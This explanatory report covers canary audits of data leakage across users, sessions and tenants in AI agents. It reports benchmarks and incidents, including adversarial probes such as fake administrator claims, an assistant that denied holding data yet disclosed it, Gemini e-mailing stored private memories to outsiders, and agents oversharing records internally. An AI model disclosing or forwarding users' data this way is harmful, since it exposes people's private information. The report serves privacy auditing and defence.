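# Canary audits of leakage across users, sessions and tenants in deployed AI agents, and what they statistically guarantee

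## What is a leak across contexts, and how does a canary reveal one?

A canary audit tests whether information that someone gave an AI agent in one setting turns up in another, where it does not belong. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it keep notes, look things up and use tools such as e-mail or a database. A context is the setting in which the agent receives information, such as one user's account, one conversation, one customer company or one group of people in a shared chat. A boundary is the line between two contexts. The auditor plants a canary, which is a unique, harmless string or fact, on one side of a boundary that information should not cross, then uses the agent from the other side and looks for the canary.

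A canary that appears outside the context where it was planted is close to proof of a leak. When no canary appears, the result is much harder to interpret, and most of the statistics in this field are meant for that case.

### How an agent remembers

As Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a model almost never learns from its chats, and its parameters stay the same after training. Its "memory" is text that the application around the model saves and sends to it with later messages. When an assistant suggests a restaurant and allows for a gluten allergy, the application has found an old note and added it to the model's input.

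A note reaches the model in several steps. The agent writes something down, either because the user asked or because the software picked out a remark as worth keeping. It often summarises a long conversation in a few lines. It stores the result, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves the stored items that look relevant and assembles the context by joining instructions, notes, documents and the request into the exact text that the model receives for that call. The model then answers or acts through a tool. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the same life cycle into six phases, including sharing between agents or users, and forgetting.

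Every step leaves copies, and any of them can cross a boundary. The assembled context deserves the most attention, because if another user's note has reached it, the boundary has already failed, whether or not the model repeats the note.

### The boundaries, and how they fail

The most familiar boundary is between two users of one service. It failed at ChatGPT in March 2023 because of a fault outside the language model, and OpenAI published a detailed account of the cause. Its servers kept user data in a cache, a fast temporary store, and connected to it through a shared pool of connections. If a server dropped a request after sending it to the cache but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it, even if that request was for a different user. Some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. For 1.2%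 of the paying subscribers active during one nine-hour window, details such as a name, an e-mail address and the last four digits of a card may also have been visible to other users.

A tenant is a customer, typically a company, whose data a vendor keeps on the same systems as other customers' data. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineer's blog post, describes two small mistakes that can expose one tenant's data to another. One query may lack the filter that limits a search of a shared index to the tenant's own documents. Or a cache may store each answer under the wording of the question alone, so that a company asking for a summary of "my latest invoice" receives the summary of another company's. Something similar appears to have happened at the accounting-software firm Sage. Futurism relays a report that a customer asked the firm's assistant for recent invoices and got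 data from other accounts. Sage called it a minor issue and denied that sensitive information had leaked.

Sessions can leak into each other even when the user stays the same. For example, a user pastes an e-mail into a chat for a summary, the e-mail happens to contain the words "save this", and the agent saves the contents permanently. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, used test conversations built on this pattern. A cruder cause is a reused sandbox, the closed-off workspace in which an agent runs code. Temporary files from one run remain when the next starts, and the next run may belong to another tenant.

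Even within one organisation, different people should see different information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent learns one scientist's crystallography methods and writes them into a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals an unpublished line of research. This can happen even if every filter works, because the agent didn't keep track of whose information it was when merging it into the shared notes.

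Deletion sets a boundary in time, after which an agent should no longer hold the deleted information. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the original record may not be enough, because the agent may have copied the information into summaries, embeddings or caches. Summaries can link a single remark to a lot of stored text. Lin and colleagues cite figures for LinEra, a memory system that records which messages the software could see when it wrote each note, and erases the note if any of those messages is deleted. Deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the notes when the software summarised whole sessions, against 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. Those percentages count every note that could have drawn on a deleted message, including notes that did not.

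The last boundary is between the service and everyone outside it. When an agent with access to e-mail writes a message, the user's stored memories may be in its context, and some of them can end up in the message. Jarin and colleagues demonstrated this with Google's Gemini.

### When a flow of information counts as a leak

Whether any of these flows is a leak depends on who may see the information. A patient can properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor should not pass it to the patient's employer. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) applies this principle in a test of memory shared between users. It takes its privacy labels from individual survey responses, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user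 and not for another. *PersistBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to the memory stored about a single user. It counts a health note that distorts an answer about money as leakage, unless the note is relevant to the question. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a memory has leaked once it has demonstrably shaped a routine output, even if no reader could work out what the memory contained.

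Access control offers a narrower definition that a program can check. In the version that Lin and colleagues give, for any query q and any requester π, retrieval R may return only those entries m whose permitted audience includes π:

R(q, π) ⊆ { m : π ∈ scope(m) }

The rule works for single entries with a known owner. Separate checks are needed for summaries made from several people's entries, and for whether a permitted reader should get the fact in a particular conversation. Canary audits mostly test cases where the two definitions agree, since under any plausible norm one company should not receive a random string from another company's files.

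### Leak or invention?

In 2026 a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, asked about a serial port and got back file paths, terminal output and error logs that seemed to come from someone else's computer. Cursor's staff replied in the forum thread *Cross-session content leakage* that the model had made them up. They argued that the unfamiliar paths had all failed with a "File not found" error, whereas a real leak would have led to real files. This is weak evidence, because the user reported that the commands had run on the user's own machine, where a stranger's real paths would fail too. Cursor's backend logs were better evidence, since they showed one session on one host under one user. But the user could not inspect those logs, and the staff conceded that a hallucination and a real leak look the same from the user's side.

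The doubt can also lead reviewers to reject a true report. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a write-up on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, describes how ChatGPT produced what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use. Reviewers closed the report as "Not reproducible". After an internal review validated an underlying technical issue, they reopened the report, rated it critical and paid $2,000. This did not establish whose data it was, or whether it was anyone's. Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data was another user's, but writes in the chronology that OpenAI did not confirm this.

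Some suspected leaks are never confirmed. In August 2026 a game developer said that Google's AI search had given a player the name of an unreleased character, "Vantage Tripod", which existed only in a private document. eWeek's *Did Google AI Leak Unreleased Game Content From a Private Doc?* (2026) reports that nobody reproduced the answer, and that Google said it does not scan private documents to train its foundation models. The name may have been public somewhere, or the system may have come up with it independently, since it consists of two English words.

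Planting a canary removes most of this doubt, because the auditor knows beforehand exactly what is on the other side of the boundary and has chosen something that no model would produce by accident.

### One canary, from planting to search

Computer security used planted decoys long before there were agents. In the late 1980s Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, left invented defence files on the system to hold an intruder's attention during a trace. Database administrators plant decoy customer records that no employee needs to open, so any access is a warning. The name "canary" comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues brought canaries to language models in *The Secret Sharer*. They inserted random number sequences into training text and measured how highly the trained model ranked each one among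 all the sequences they could have inserted, a score called exposure. An audit of an agent's memory also uses a random string, but checks for it in saved notes and assembled contexts rather than in trained parameters.

Suppose an auditor controls test accounts at two tenants of the same service, A and B. The auditor first generates a random string to serve as the canary. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits methods for keeping private examples in a prompt from leaking, uses 64 random hexadecimal digits. There are about 10^77 such strings, so a chance match is not a practical concern. The auditor then logs in as A and puts the string into an invoice, a saved memory or the input to a tool.

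Next, still as A, the auditor asks for the string back. If A cannot get it, the agent may never have stored it, and a clean result from B is only weak evidence that nothing leaks. Lin and colleagues ask for the same precaution in deletion tests, where a control must show that the target was present before deletion.

The auditor then logs in as B and runs probes. A probe is one query or task in a context where the canary should be unavailable. The auditor can ask B's agent for the string directly, but *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* recommends going through every plausible workflow, since an ordinary request for an invoice summary may be the one that hits the faulty cache. It also recommends sending overlapping requests from A and B. The 2023 ChatGPT fault occurred only when a request was interrupted on a busy server, so a tester sending one request at a time would have missed it.

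The last step is to search for the canary in the channels, which are the places where leaked information can be observed. These include the answer on B's screen, tool calls, logs, cache contents and the list of retrieved documents. The detector is the rule that decides whether the canary is present, and for a random string an exact text match is enough. The channel where the canary appears also helps to locate the fault. If the string is among B's retrieved documents but not in B's answer, the filter failed and the model happened not to quote the result. *Who Remembers What?* checks for planted facts in three such places: the record of the agent's work that goes to the memory writer, the user's own memory store, and another user's store.

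Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran cross-boundary probes against MemClaw, their own live memory service, adding a unique marker to the test content of each run. Separation between tenants held. Within a tenant, teams of agents were supposed to have separate memories, and measurements of how new facts spread found none crossing between teams. But when a request fetched a memory directly by its identifier, the service checked only the tenant, not the team. The operator closed this gap during the study. An audit limited to the route used in the spread measurements would have correctly found no leak there, but would have missed the gap in direct fetches.

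### False alarms, missed leaks and confidence bounds

A false positive is an alarm without a leak. *ContextLeak* also uses false facts as canaries, such as "the sun rises in the west". A model could correctly write that sentence about Venus without access to anyone's files. Jarin and colleagues make such false positives less likely by giving their invented users uncommon attributes, so that a match points to the account's memory rather than to general knowledge. Careless searching also causes false positives. One *ContextLeak* query contains the canary itself, to check whether the same string occurs in the hidden text, so a search of the logs will find the string in the question even if nothing leaked.

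A false negative is a leak that the audit misses. The agent may have reworded the canary, or B's answer may have depended on A's document without quoting it. Sensitivity is the probability that the audit detects a leak that has occurred, so a test that detects eight leaks in ten has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-negative rate of 20%. These error rates are also used to estimate privacy loss, the quantity that differential privacy limits. A fault that no probe triggers is a separate problem, because there is no leak for the audit to detect. Only more probes, or better ones, can reveal it.

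The leak rate is the probability that one probe, drawn from a stated distribution of probes, produces a leak. If an auditor runs 100 independent probes and sees no leak, the leak rate could still be 1%. At that rate, even an auditor with a perfect detector would see no leak in 100 probes about 37% of the time (0.99^100). An upper confidence bound is a ceiling on the leak rate, calculated from the audit's results. If auditors repeated the audit many times, a 95% bound would be at or above the true leak rate in at least 95 of every 100 audits, on average. This guarantee applies to the method, and doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system's leak rate is below its ceiling.

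The ceiling also applies only to the probes the auditor drew and the channels the auditor searched. Lin and colleagues include this limit in their requirement for deletion. The probability of recovering a deleted item must stay below a threshold fixed before testing, but only for declared memory stores, declared access channels and a declared distribution of probes.

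## What have canary audits of agents found so far?

Researchers who test agents for leaks nearly always find some. But the published results on large commercial assistants concern what an assistant keeps, hides or forwards about its own user. Tests of leakage between users or companies ran mostly on research systems with invented data, and several looked for labelled facts or changed answers instead of planted strings. There is therefore good evidence that assistants hold more information than they show and that shared agents mix up their users' information, but much less evidence on how often a stranger's data turns up in a commercial product.

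### One account's own memory in five commercial assistants

Jarin and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, from blood type and income to a criminal record. The values served as canaries, so they had to be plausible but rare, such as an unusual chronic illness in a young adult. To check rarity, the researchers measured how improbable each value was under GPT-2, a small older language model, compared with common alternatives.

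They then fed these attributes to test accounts in two ways. In some accounts, the user mentioned them while asking for help with an e-mail or a budget, without asking the assistant to remember anything. In others, the user pasted in a text containing a cue such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. Afterwards, the researchers probed the accounts with direct questions ("Do you remember my ...?") and with indirect prompts, such as a task that needs the attribute, a sentence to complete, or an urgent request from someone who claims to be entitled to the answer. With three repetitions of each experiment, they ran about 3,800 sessions. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, as the detector, to compare each reply with the planted value. It was right on 99% of 500 replies that two people had labelled by hand.

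To find out what the assistants had stored, the researchers deleted the chat history and left the saved memory switched on. They compared the attributes on the memory page, where users can see what the assistant has saved, with those the assistant disclosed when asked directly. Later they deleted the saved memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table gives the results for accounts without memory cues. The first two columns are shares of the 83 attributes, and the last two are leak rates, the share of replies to direct questions that disclosed the attribute's value.

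| Assistant | On the memory page | Recovered by direct questions | Leak rate, chats deleted | Leak rate, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |

(Replika's figure for deleted chats follows from the published average.)

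On average, direct questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page showed, so a user who checks that page will often get an incomplete answer. On Gemini and Copilot, the page showed none of the planted attributes. Pasted text with memory cues made the assistants store more. The share of attributes that Copilot stored, by any of the measures, rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude kept no identifiers, such as phone numbers, without cues but kept half of them with cues.

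These figures count a correct reply as proof of storage, but the assistant could also have guessed. The usual safeguard is to test control accounts that never received the attributes, to measure how often the assistant is right by luck. Jarin and colleagues report no control accounts. A lucky guess is unlikely for a surname or an illness because the values are rare, but the attributes also include gender, marital status and country, which an assistant that guesses will sometimes get right.

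The deletion test supplies part of the missing control. After everything was deleted, direct questions recovered nothing from Gemini and almost nothing from Claude, so these two seldom guess correctly when asked this way. ChatGPT, Copilot and Replika have no comparable baseline. But some of what ChatGPT still disclosed after deletion is hard to explain as lucky guesses, including ulcerative colitis, the approval of an H-1B work visa and estrangement from parents.

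If the replies do reflect stored data, deletion had little effect on Copilot, where it lowered the leak rate by only one percentage point. Yet in the Copilot accounts with pasted text, the rate after the same deletion was 1.9%. Deletion may have worked for some accounts and not others, or Microsoft may have changed something during those two months. Two invented people per service are too few to tell which explanation is right. Some of the remaining data may also have disappeared after the 48-hour wait, because providers acknowledge that deletion takes time to spread through their systems. Gemini lacked the option to delete all memories, so the researchers followed Google's alternative instructions.

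The findings depended heavily on the choice of probe, and an audit that used only direct questions would have missed disclosures by both Copilot and Replika. When asked directly, Copilot replied that it did not have the user's date of birth, but it gave the date in response to an adversarial prompt. Replika withheld some health attributes when asked directly but disclosed them every time a task called for them.

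The last experiment tested whether information leaked to outsiders by e-mail. Gemini was the only one of the five assistants that would send e-mail on its own, so the researchers gave it that tool and read what the recipients got. They counted an attribute as leaked if it was in the e-mail but nowhere in the current session, which left stored memory as the only likely source. The leak rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) leaked at least once. The rate for identifiers was only 10%, but Gemini sent a home address, a mother's maiden name and the details of a miscarriage. The test assumed that the assistant had received a suitable prompt, either from an attacker or in carelessly pasted text. It also used accounts with every kind of memory switched on and with the pasted memory cues. The rate for everyday e-mail could therefore be far lower.

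In all of these tests the information belonged to the account the researchers were probing, so none of them shows one customer's data reaching another.

### Leaks that never reach the final answer

An outside auditor of a commercial assistant can read its replies and, with some effort, the e-mails it sends, but information also passes through messages between agents, shared memory, tool calls and logs inside the system. A benchmark of agent teams, run between October 2025 and January 2026, indicates roughly how much an auditor misses by reading only the final answer.

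The benchmark consists of 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The agent needs only a few fields from the private records supplied with each task, and any other private field that appears in a channel counts as a leak. Five models ran every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegates to a worker. Two of the models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, and the other three were Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. All five date from 2024, so their leak rates are a poor guide to current products, but the differences between channels come largely from how agent teams work.

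| Where the private field appeared | Share of 4,979 runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these channels, two agents | 68.9% |

The pair's final answers leaked less than the single agent's, but in 2,076 runs a private field leaked inside the system even though the final answer was clean. That is 41.7% of all runs, and about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. All five models leaked more in internal messages than in final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of its final answers and 28.1% of its internal messages, and GPT-4o in 17.2% and 76.8%.

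The likely reason is that a coordinator that delegates a job tends to pass on the whole record, because the worker might need any of it, and the worker then writes an answer that contains only what the user wanted. Attacks made little difference, since the internal messages leaked about as often in the half of the tasks with no attack. Output filters don't stop these internal leaks because they see only the output. On a smaller set of tasks, one such filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% and left the internal rate at 31%. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, the agents also sent private data to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

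Some of these leaks don't disclose data to any unauthorised person. If a coordinator sends a patient's full history to an agent that only needs an appointment date, it breaks the rule that each part of a system should get only the data it needs, but no unauthorised person has read the history. The 68.8% is therefore best read as a rate of oversharing. Oversharing becomes a leak between users when someone else's session can read from the same channel, such as a shared memory, or when other tenants' staff can open a log that contains the data.

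The benchmark also breaks down the leaks by detector. Some private fields held unique marker strings, others held realistic fake identifiers such as card numbers, and others held facts in ordinary language. Three detectors ran in order: an exact search for the markers, a search for known formats, and a language model as judge. The benchmark credited each leak to the first detector that caught it, which gave 18 leaks (8%) to the exact search, 24 (10%) to the format search and 184 (82%) to the judge.

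An exact search can only find a marker where someone has planted one, so the 8% depends on how many of the fields carried markers. With a marker in every field, the share would have been higher by an unknown amount, so the split doesn't show that canaries miss more than 80% of leaks. The benchmark's designers suggest that models have learned to suppress such obvious strings. That may be true, but a small number of markers would produce the same result. Measuring how often an agent rewords a canary beyond recognition would take a separate experiment. On labelled samples, the judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages. The designers call their leak rates lower bounds because of the misses, but false alarms push the rates up, and a run with many messages is more likely to contain one.

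### Colleagues who share one agent

Real leakage between users is easiest to study where several people deliberately share an agent. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one person's working habits end up in an agent's shared memory and the agent then applies them to someone else.

The experiments used two research systems, both running on GPT-4o. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It saves each question with its solution and retrieves similar past solutions as examples when anyone asks something new. The other is an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace and sees the whole history of its conversations with every user. The researchers wrote 34 conventions that make sense for the person who introduces them. For instance, one user wants the number of a patient's hospital visits given only as "zero" or "nonzero". When another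 user later asks how many visits a different patient made, the system answers "nonzero" instead of 1.

The researchers paired each convention with up to three tasks from other users that the agent could solve without it. They ran each pair three times and compared the results with and without the earlier conversation in memory. The conventions spoiled 59.6% of the runs on one hospital database, 70.7% on another and 57.4% in the Slack workspace.

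This information crossed from one user to another because both systems share their memory by design. No secret was involved and no filter failed. The information is often a rounding rule or an extra condition in a database query, and its only trace is a changed answer, so a search for a planted string would have found nothing. In one of the hospital databases, nearly all the failures were wrong answers stated confidently, and the second user had no way to notice the errors.

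Yang and colleagues also tested a defence in which a language model rewrites each conversation to remove personal conventions before storage. In Slack, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. In the hospital databases it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The rewriting cleaned up the text, but the saved solutions still contained code that followed the old convention, and the agent copied it. An auditor who reads the stored notes but not the stored code could also miss the convention.

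The rates are high partly because the researchers wrote conventions that would cause a checkable error and chose later tasks on related subjects. The results show how easily a convention spreads once someone makes a related request, but not how often this happens in an ordinary office. The tests also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and information that really is private. Its benchmark has 265 scenarios in which a team shares one agentic system for a job such as assigning tickets, scheduling or discharging a patient from hospital. Each fact in a scenario has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which team members may know it. For example, a manager who is scheduling a meeting may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the employee is seeing a doctor. The second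 label makes it possible to count leaks between users.

The researchers tested eight models in three set-ups: one agent that serves everybody, a group with one agent per person and a coordinator, and a group of personal agents that talk directly to each other. In the two group designs, between 10.2% and 33.6% of the facts that a colleague should not have seen reached that colleague's agent, depending on the model and the design. The lowest figure was for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, with agents talking directly. For the single agent, the researchers assumed a risk of 100% instead of measuring leakage, because everyone talks to an agent that has all the facts.

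Agents can also use private facts that the task does not need, and the single agent's results for this are real measurements. Averaged over the models, the single agent used 36.8% of such facts, compared with 26.4% for groups with a coordinator and 19.0% for groups without one. The groups' rates were lower partly because they shared less of everything, including facts the task required. GPT-6 Astra completed 76.3% of the tasks correctly as a single agent and 41.9% in the group without a coordinator. If any violation or missing fact counts as a failure, at least 79.6% of runs failed in every combination of model and design.

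In the group without a coordinator, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, adding memory (private stores plus a shared one) reduced leaks in the messages between agents but increased leaks across the whole system. Under the strictest privacy instruction, inappropriate facts in the messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, because the agents read from memory instead of asking each other. Someone auditing only the messages would have reported that privacy had improved. But over the whole system, the share of facts that reached the wrong person rose from 14.9–28.0% without memory to 35.6–50.0% with it, depending on the strictness of the instruction.

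Random strings used as canaries may miss leaks that occur when the model itself decides what to pass on. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on personal facts irrelevant to the task in only 0.2% of cases, but it passed on private details attached to a useful fact in 35.7% of cases and facts that merely looked relevant to the decision in 42.9%. A string of random digits in somebody's profile resembles the irrelevant facts, so the model may leave it out and still pass on a medical appointment. A broken cache or search filter, by contrast, leaks the string as easily as any other data.

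Gupta and colleagues count a fact as leaked if it got out in any of three runs, so their rates are higher than they would be for a single run. They used a pair of language models to detect leaks, and the pair agreed with the majority of human judges on 88.7% of decisions. People who checked part of the benchmark agreed with its labels on who may know what in 80.6% of cases, so a violation rate of around 10% could partly reflect disputed labels. The teams and their facts are synthetic, and the memory lasts for only one task, so the benchmark doesn't cover facts that resurface weeks later.

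### Companies that share one index

The rule between tenants is stricter and simpler, because one company's documents should never appear in another company's search results. Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested this in *Securing the Agent* with OGX, an open-source server for agents formerly called Llama Stack. They created three fictional tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and gave one search system access to all 300.

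A search engine ranks documents by how well they match the question, regardless of who may read them. If a finance user asks about an engineering matter, the best matches are engineering's documents. The defence is a gate that checks the user's permissions before the search and again on each result. The researchers tested searches with and without the gate, and with the agent's control loop running either on the user's side or on the server. In each of the four configurations, they sent 300 probes from one tenant for another tenant's documents, and counted a leak whenever the search returned at least one unauthorised passage.

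Without the gate, 98% to 100% of the probes leaked, compared with none when it was in place. Another 90 probes contained malicious instructions, such as a false claim to be an administrator. Without the gate, 72 of these returned another tenant's data when the control loop ran on the user's side, and 56 did when it ran on the server. With the gate, none did in either setup. This kind of gate is hard to bypass with malicious instructions because the search never returns the forbidden passage to the model.

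The 98% to 100% leak rate is a poor guide to how often real systems leak, because the probes asked for exactly what the other tenant had and no gate blocked them. In a separate test with artificial data, 52% of ungated queries leaked, so the rate depends heavily on the queries. The ungated runs are more useful as a positive control. They show that the same probes can detect leaks, which makes the zero leaks with the gate believable. Even so, zero leaks in 300 independent probes is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%.

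The zeros also hold only for the route the researchers tested. The gate still scored perfectly when the control loop ran on the user's side, but a user with a modified program could skip the gated search and call an ungated one. Margalit and colleagues found the same kind of gap in direct fetches.

The test counted retrieved passages and did not check the model's output. This helps in finding leaks, because a passage in the wrong tenant's search results is already a failure, however the model rewords it. But the method assumes that the ownership labels are correct. If someone files a finance document under engineering, the gate will show it to engineers and the test will not report a leak. A canary in the document's text would catch this, because the auditor knows who planted it regardless of the label.

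A search that hardly works can also get a perfect score on leakage. Some databases cannot apply the permission filter during the search, so the server removes forbidden passages afterwards. In a test of this method with 100 passages, the top five results still included all the right ones. With 50,000 passages, the search found only 0.2% of them, because other tenants' documents had taken up nearly all the places before the filter removed them. Nothing leaked, but tenants could rarely find their own files. An auditor would miss this failure without also searching for the canary from the account that planted it.

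Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested their own proposed architecture with invented tenants and a simplified login system. They write that companies in telecommunications, finance and other industries use the framework in production, but the experiment did not involve those installations.

### Strangers on a commercial service

No one in these studies planted a string in one customer's account on a large commercial assistant and then searched for it from a stranger's account. Jarin and colleagues came closest, but they tested one account at a time. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work on how commercial agents manage long-term memory. Margalit and colleagues did probe across tenants on a live service, but it was one they operate. Evidence about leakage between strangers on the large assistants comes mainly from incidents, such as the ChatGPT fault of March 2023, and from user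 reports that are hard to confirm.

A small change to Jarin and colleagues' design would begin to fill this gap. They had two invented people on each service, so they could have asked one person's account for the other's attributes. For attributes such as gender or country, the share of correct replies would have shown how often the service guesses correctly, which the study did not measure. For a random nine-digit number, even one correct reply would have been strong evidence of a leak between accounts.

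A clean result from such a test would still be weak evidence, because faults of this kind can be as rare and brief as the one in 2023. An outside auditor also cannot send unlimited probes. Jarin and colleagues had to drop xAI's Grok because its bot detection blocked them, and the French assistant Mistral because free accounts allowed only about 25 messages a day. Their data collection took about 400 hours and included about 62,000 probing turns. If one request in a million returned a stranger's data, 62,000 independent probes would miss the fault about 94% of the time.

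## What does the exposure metric measure, and can it be used on an agent?

A language model can memorise a string from its training text without printing it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) designed the exposure score to detect this. The score works well for this, but an agent's memory is mostly saved text outside the model, and many commercial services don't return the probabilities the score requires. Auditors of agents therefore usually need a substitute, and each one measures something slightly different.

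### From a rank to a score in bits

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these along a string gives the probability of the whole string. To test for memorisation, the auditor chooses a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills the blanks at random and puts the sentence into the training text. After training, the auditor computes the probability of the same sentence with each of the billion possible numbers and sorts them from most to least likely. The planted number's place in that list is its rank, and

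exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

For a billion candidates the first term is 29.9, which is also the highest possible score.

| Rank among a billion | Exposure in bits | Chance of ranking at least this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
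| 1,000,000,000 | 0 | certain |

The score reflects how much the model helps someone guess the number. Without the model, the search takes about 500 million guesses on average. With a model that ranks the number 1,000th, it takes 1,000 guesses, which is 500,000 times fewer, or 18.9 bits. The definition adds one bit so that the score never falls below zero, so a model that has learned nothing about the canary typically scores 1.

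A single canary can score high by chance. If the model has memorised nothing, about a quarter of the canaries will score above 2 bits and about one in a thousand above 10, so an audit with 1,000 canaries should produce one score of around 10 bits. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, recommends comparing results with this baseline. The average score by chance is about 1.44, because a few high scores raise it, and Jagielski prefers the median, which is 1.

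A model may not print a canary even if the canary ranks first. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the planted number 281265017 ranked first among all billion candidates and was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it by a single digit. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so choosing the most likely digit at each step would have produced a wrong number.

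### Estimating the rank

Scoring a billion strings is slow, and longer canaries have too many alternatives to score them all. The simplest shortcut is to score a random sample of the alternatives and see what share are at least as likely as the planted canary. If 31 out of 1,000 are, the exposure is about log₂(1,000/31), or 5 bits.

Sampling works poorly for the canaries that matter most, because they outrank every decoy in the sample. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted codes with 2^43 possible values and compared each one with 19,999 random decoys, which capped the exposure score at 14.29 bits. At 95% confidence, a code that ranked first could still have up to about 1.3 billion untested codes ahead of it.

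Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure by extrapolation. They fitted a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with one side stretched, to the sampled scores and calculated how much of the curve lay beyond the planted canary's score. A standard test on a million samples found no difference between the curve and the data. The estimate can exceed the true maximum, which helps to distinguish a canary that ranks first by a small margin from one that does so by a large one. But for a strongly memorised canary, the estimate depends on the extreme end of the curve, where there are hardly any samples to check it against.

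### What the original experiments found

The 2019 experiments used recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. One had about 600,000 parameters and was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news, to which the researchers had added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120". When they typed the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

They then tested whether high exposure meant that someone could recover a canary. For a format with about 2^30 possible strings, their search algorithm always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The search needed about 100,000 queries to find a memorised nine-digit number, instead of a billion.

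Real secrets behaved similarly when Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the e-mails of Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. They recovered three of the ten secrets they tested, including a social security number with an exposure of 32, but not a credit card number with an exposure of 36. The length of the numbers probably explains this. An exposure score means little without the maximum for its format, which is 29.9 bits for nine digits and about 53 for sixteen. The social security number's 32, an extrapolated estimate, was already past its maximum, while the card number's 36 was well below.

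The test closest to this report's subject was on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in e-mails. Google had trained it on the e-mails of millions of users, so text it memorised from one user's e-mails could appear in suggestions to another. The researchers planted canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. They found no measurable memorisation of the rare ones. Even the canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low for their search to recover it.

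The usual remedies for overfitting did not stop memorisation in the smaller models. Training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise, cut the exposure of one canary from 31 to about 3 or less.

### Why agents are harder to score

Calculating exposure requires a probability for every candidate, but most agents return only text. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) state in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that their attacks need log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to tokens. They cite methods for recovering log-probabilities when a service hides them.

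Several services hide log-probabilities. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why these models returned none and was told that the 3.x models intentionally no longer do. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that rejects requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. However, a developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got log-probabilities from both models by switching reasoning off. Even when log-probabilities are available, they may be of little use. One interface that Microsoft documents returns them only for the token the model chose and a few of the most likely alternatives. The next token of a random string will seldom be among those, so the auditor cannot score the whole string.

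Where the memory is stored is a bigger obstacle. If A's canary is in a database of notes and nobody has trained the model on it, the model's parameters contain no trace of it, so its exposure will be at chance level even if the boundary between A and B is completely broken. The original test still makes sense if a provider trains its models on users' conversations, but only the provider is likely to have the access needed to run it properly.

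### Scoring the assembled context

An operator who runs an open-weight model can get all the probabilities, and so can take the assembled context from B's session, add a request for the canary, and compare the probability of A's canary with that of random decoys. This measures how much information about the canary has reached B's context.

If the entire canary is in the context, a text search is a much easier way to find it. The probabilities are useful when only part of the canary is there. Suppose a summary kept only the first four digits of a nine-digit canary. A search for the full number would find nothing. But if the model ranks the 100,000 numbers that begin with those digits ahead of all others, the exposure will be at least 13.3 bits. A score that high would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries.

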